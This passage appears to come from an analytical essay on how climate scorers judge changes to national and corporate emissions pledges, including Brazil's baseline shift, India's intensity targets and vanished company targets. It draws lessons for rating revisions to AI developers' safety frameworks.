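Scorers described Brazil's 2020 update differently. In *STATEMENT* (2020), issued just after the announcement, WRI's climate director in Brazil called the target "no stronger" than the 2015 target, which is true of the percentage. In the *CAT Climate Target Update Tracker*, Climate Action Tracker's analysts recalculated the target and found that the new baseline added over 400 million tonnes to the emissions allowed in both 2025 and 2030. They concluded that Brazil had weakened its pledge, but still had to classify the update as "did not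 increase ambition".

Outsiders could do this calculation because Brazil's original pledge also gave its emissions limits in tonnes, 1.3 Gt for 2025 and 1.2 Gt for 2030 (Climate Action Tracker, 2020). The updated pledge omitted these figures and referred readers to a national inventory.

If Brazil's new accounts are more accurate and raise future emissions on paper as well as past ones, part of the extra allowance is only a change in bookkeeping. Climate Action Tracker counters that the estimates for the past had changed but the situation for the future had not. Brazil could have avoided the problem by adjusting the percentage when it changed the baseline.

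The update also turned Brazil's 2030 target from an indicative one into a commitment and added a goal of climate neutrality by 2060 that depended on foreign money. It dropped the aims of stopping illegal deforestation and restoring forests. The limit in tonnes covers most of what these changes were meant to achieve, so the analysts could still judge the 2030 pledge looser overall.

Climate Action Tracker says that Brazil's update broke the progression rule, but the legal position is less certain. *Scientific and legal analysis of the new Nationally Determined Contribution (NDC)* (La Rovere, Prolo and Borges, 2021) treats the update as a new version of Brazil's first pledge rather than a second one. If this reading is right, the case may depend on whether Article 4.11 permits a downward adjustment, which is disputed.

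Anthropic's change to its research threshold has the same structure, because the required doubling stayed while the baseline moved.

A country can also loosen its limits without revising past figures. According to *Self-defined progression and the limits of the Paris ratchet*, India raised all three of its numerical targets in its pledge for 2035, which satisfies the wording of Article 4.3. But if India's economy grows by 5% to 8% a year, the new pledge lets its emissions grow faster between 2030 and 2035 than the old one did between 2020 and 2030.

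This is possible because India limits its emissions per unit of economic output, called emissions intensity, and the new pledge requires intensity to fall only half as fast. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the economy grows by 6.5% a year. If intensity falls by 3% a year, emissions grow by

1.065 × 0.97 − 1 ≈ 3.3%

and if it falls by 1.5%, they grow by

1.065 × 0.985 − 1 ≈ 4.9%

Intensity is lower in 2035 than in 2030 either way, so the target looks stricter. The same article finds related problems with the reference level China chose for its 2035 pledge and with what the EU decided to count in its own. It recommends comparing the absolute emissions that successive pledges allow.

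### What the latest round and the longer record show

According to Carbon Brief's *UNEP* (2025), 95% of countries missed the February 2025 deadline for submitting their 2035 pledges. By September 2025, only 13 countries, with less than 1% of global emissions, had updated their 2030 targets.

The fullest recent count comes from the UN climate secretariat's October 2026 review. Business Standard's *Current climate pledges will cut emissions by just 6% by 2035* (2026) reports that the review covers 127 new pledges from 154 parties, since the EU and its members share one. If countries keep these pledges, global emissions in 2035 will be 6% below their 2019 level, or 9% below if countries also meet the parts that depend on conditions such as foreign finance. Limiting warming to 1.5°C would take a cut of about 60%.

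A year earlier, the UN had estimated a cut of 10%. The Straits Times' *World's climate pledges would cut emissions a tenth of what's needed* (2026) explains that the earlier estimate had to model many pledges that hadn't arrived, and that it still included the United States, which has since left the agreement. The change since then therefore doesn't mean that the remaining countries weakened their pledges.

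UNEP's figure for the new pledges sounds better, a cut of 11–15% by 2035, but it measures from 2025. Global emissions have grown by about 0.8% a year over the past decade. At that rate they rose by about 5% between 2019 and 2025, so a cut of 11% from the 2025 level is a cut of

1 − 0.89 × 1.05 ≈ 7%

from the 2019 level, and 15% becomes about 11%. Most of the difference between the two UN reports therefore seems to come from the baseline.

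The longer record looks more encouraging at first. Climate Action Tracker's *Warming Projections Global Update* (2025) puts expected warming by 2100 under existing policies at 2.6°C, down from 3.6°C in 2015. The update concludes that the Paris Agreement works and that countries would probably not have made this progress without it.

They may be right about the agreement as a whole, but the timing doesn't fit the ratchet well. Most of the improvement came in the first five years, before the first large round of updated pledges, and the projection has hardly moved since about 2020. The analysts say it stalled because growth in clean technology and continued expansion of fossil fuels cancelled each other out. Solar and wind power have also grown faster than even optimistic forecasts, which could have lowered the projection even without a progression rule.

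Climate Action Tracker's *Warming Projections Global Update* (2026) puts warming at 2.7°C under current policies and 2.6°C if countries meet their targets for 2030 and 2035. The second figure is still the same as it was before the latest round of pledges, in which 154 parties took part.

Small movements in these projections often have nothing to do with what governments promised. A drop of 0.1°C in the tracker's 2025 figure came largely from a better model of China's emissions. Changes of method accounted for 0.1°C of the apparent improvement in UNEP's *Emissions Gap Report 2025* (2025). UNEP's outlook worsened in 2026 because the United States had left and historical emissions were revised upward, according to NDTV's *World On Track For 2.6 Degrees Celsius Warming This Century* (2026). Climate scorers have more data than anyone who rates AI frameworks, but their series still drift by about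 as much as the yearly change the scorers are trying to detect.

### Pledges and policies

Scorers keep two projections for each country, one for its pledge and one for the policies it has in force. The United Arab Emirates shows why. Climate Action Tracker's *RELEASE* on its 2035 pledge puts its expected emissions in 2030 at 22% above the target for that year and 53% above the new target for 2035. The new target is therefore

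1 − 1.22 ÷ 1.53 ≈ 20%

lower than the old one. Someone who compared the pledges would record a clear tightening by a country that isn't on course to meet the pledge it already had.

Countries also sometimes exceed their targets. India reached its target of getting half its generating capacity from non-fossil sources ahead of schedule. When a target is weaker than a country's existing policies, Climate Action Tracker bases its projection on the policies, so the target does not lower the country's projected emissions.

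Policies can also loosen while a pledge stays the same. NewClimate Institute's *Progress of major emitters towards climate targets* (2025) projects emissions for 25 countries. Its lowest estimate for 2030 rose by about 1.5 Gt in a year, mostly because the United States rolled back its regulations.

The gap between pledges and policies can shrink simply because a party abandons its pledge. On UNEP's 2026 figures, current policies lead to 2.8°C of warming and full implementation of the pledges to 2.6°C. Mail & Guardian's *UN warns world will exceed 1.5°C global warming target* (2026) reports that the two have moved closer together largely because UNEP replaced the American pledge with American policies.

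### Company targets that disappeared

AI developers may have more in common with companies that set their own climate targets than with governments, which have a treaty and a public registry. *Limited accountability and awareness of corporate emissions target outcomes* (Jiang, Kim and Lu, 2025) examines the outcomes for 1,041 companies with targets due in 2020. Of these, 633 (61%) reported success, 88 failed, and 320 had targets that "disappeared", meaning that the researchers could find no reported outcome.

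The failure rate depends on how many of the 320 companies whose targets disappeared had met them. It would be about 8.5% (88 ÷ 1,041) if all of them had and 39% (408 ÷ 1,041) if none had. Companies have good reason to publish their successes, so the true rate is probably well above the lower figure. The pandemic cut emissions in 2020, which must have helped some companies meet their targets.

Finnair is one of the companies that stopped mentioning a climate target once it came due. Its financial statements left out its 2020 target when that year arrived, according to Columbia News Service's *How Companies are Shifting Climate Goalposts and Evading Accountability* (2025). The airline had instead set two new targets, to roughly halve its carbon emissions by 2025 and to reach net zero by 2045. Someone who compared only the old and new targets would have seen growing ambition and missed that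 the first target had been dropped.

Hardly anyone noticed the failures. The media covered only three of the 88, and Jiang and colleagues found no significant reaction from investors. The argument that a company would keep a public promise to protect its reputation assumes that people would notice if it didn't. Anthropic's promise to pause got far more attention than most climate targets, so dropping it probably did some harm to the company's reputation. But few people would notice if a developer dropped a promise to repeat a test every quarter.

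### What framework scorers could borrow

The most useful habit is to measure the old and new promises against the same baseline. Someone comparing two versions of Anthropic's research threshold could restate the new one as a multiple of the 2018–2024 pace. If the baseline has to change, as UNEP's did, scorers can publish results against both the old and new baselines.

Outsiders have to do the recalculation, because Brazil's own account of its update would have shown an unchanged percentage. Climate analysts can usually recalculate a pledge from public inventories, but only a few evaluators, such as METR, have seen the figures needed to restate Anthropic's threshold. A developer could make this easier by also stating the limit in absolute terms, as Brazil did in 2015.

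Separate scores for pledges and policies would also suit AI companies, whose conduct has often changed differently from their written frameworks. Climate Action Tracker gives no credit for a target that existing policies already beat, but this rule is harder to apply to AI companies. A developer that wrote its current testing into its framework would get no credit, even though it would have given up some freedom to stop testing. A label such as "already current practice" would show that the promise matches existing conduct without treating it as worthless.

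Climate scorers also leave some pledges unscored. Zhu's codebook assigns a direction to every matched commitment, even when the two versions use baselines that outsiders cannot convert. A "not comparable" code would be more accurate for changes like Google's move from "2020-2024 rates" to "historical rates". Scorers would have to report how often they used it, because the scored results can be misleading when many commitments are left out. In Climate Action Tracker's first round, 93 of the 128 submissions had no score.

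The study of company targets suggests also coding each dated promise in an old framework by whether the developer kept it, missed it or never reported the outcome. Anthropic's archive of roadmap goals already makes this possible for one document.

### Where the comparison breaks down

A tonne of carbon dioxide does the same damage whichever country emits it, so scorers can add up pledges and calculate how much a weaker one would add to global emissions. AI frameworks have no common unit, so the result of combining their changes depends heavily on the netting rule. Even the few numbers in them, such as a speed-up in research or the share of attacks that a filter stops, measure different things.

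No law requires each version of a safety framework to go further than the last, and even California's law lets a developer loosen its framework if it gives a reason. A rule requiring progression would make it harder to weaken a framework quietly, but the record of the Paris Agreement gives little reason to expect much from such a rule if each party chooses its own measure of progress. The rule could also make developers more cautious about what they promise. A strict version would have kept unworkable requirements in place, such as the safety margin in Anthropic's first policy. A party that finds the rule too demanding can also leave, as the United States left the Paris Agreement.

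Countries also revise their pledges in rounds, for the same target year, so scorers can compare them even when many are late. AI developers revise their frameworks whenever they choose, but scorers could create a regular cycle by comparing the texts in force on the same date each year. Five small revisions in a year would then count as one change, and a company that revised nothing would still appear in the record.
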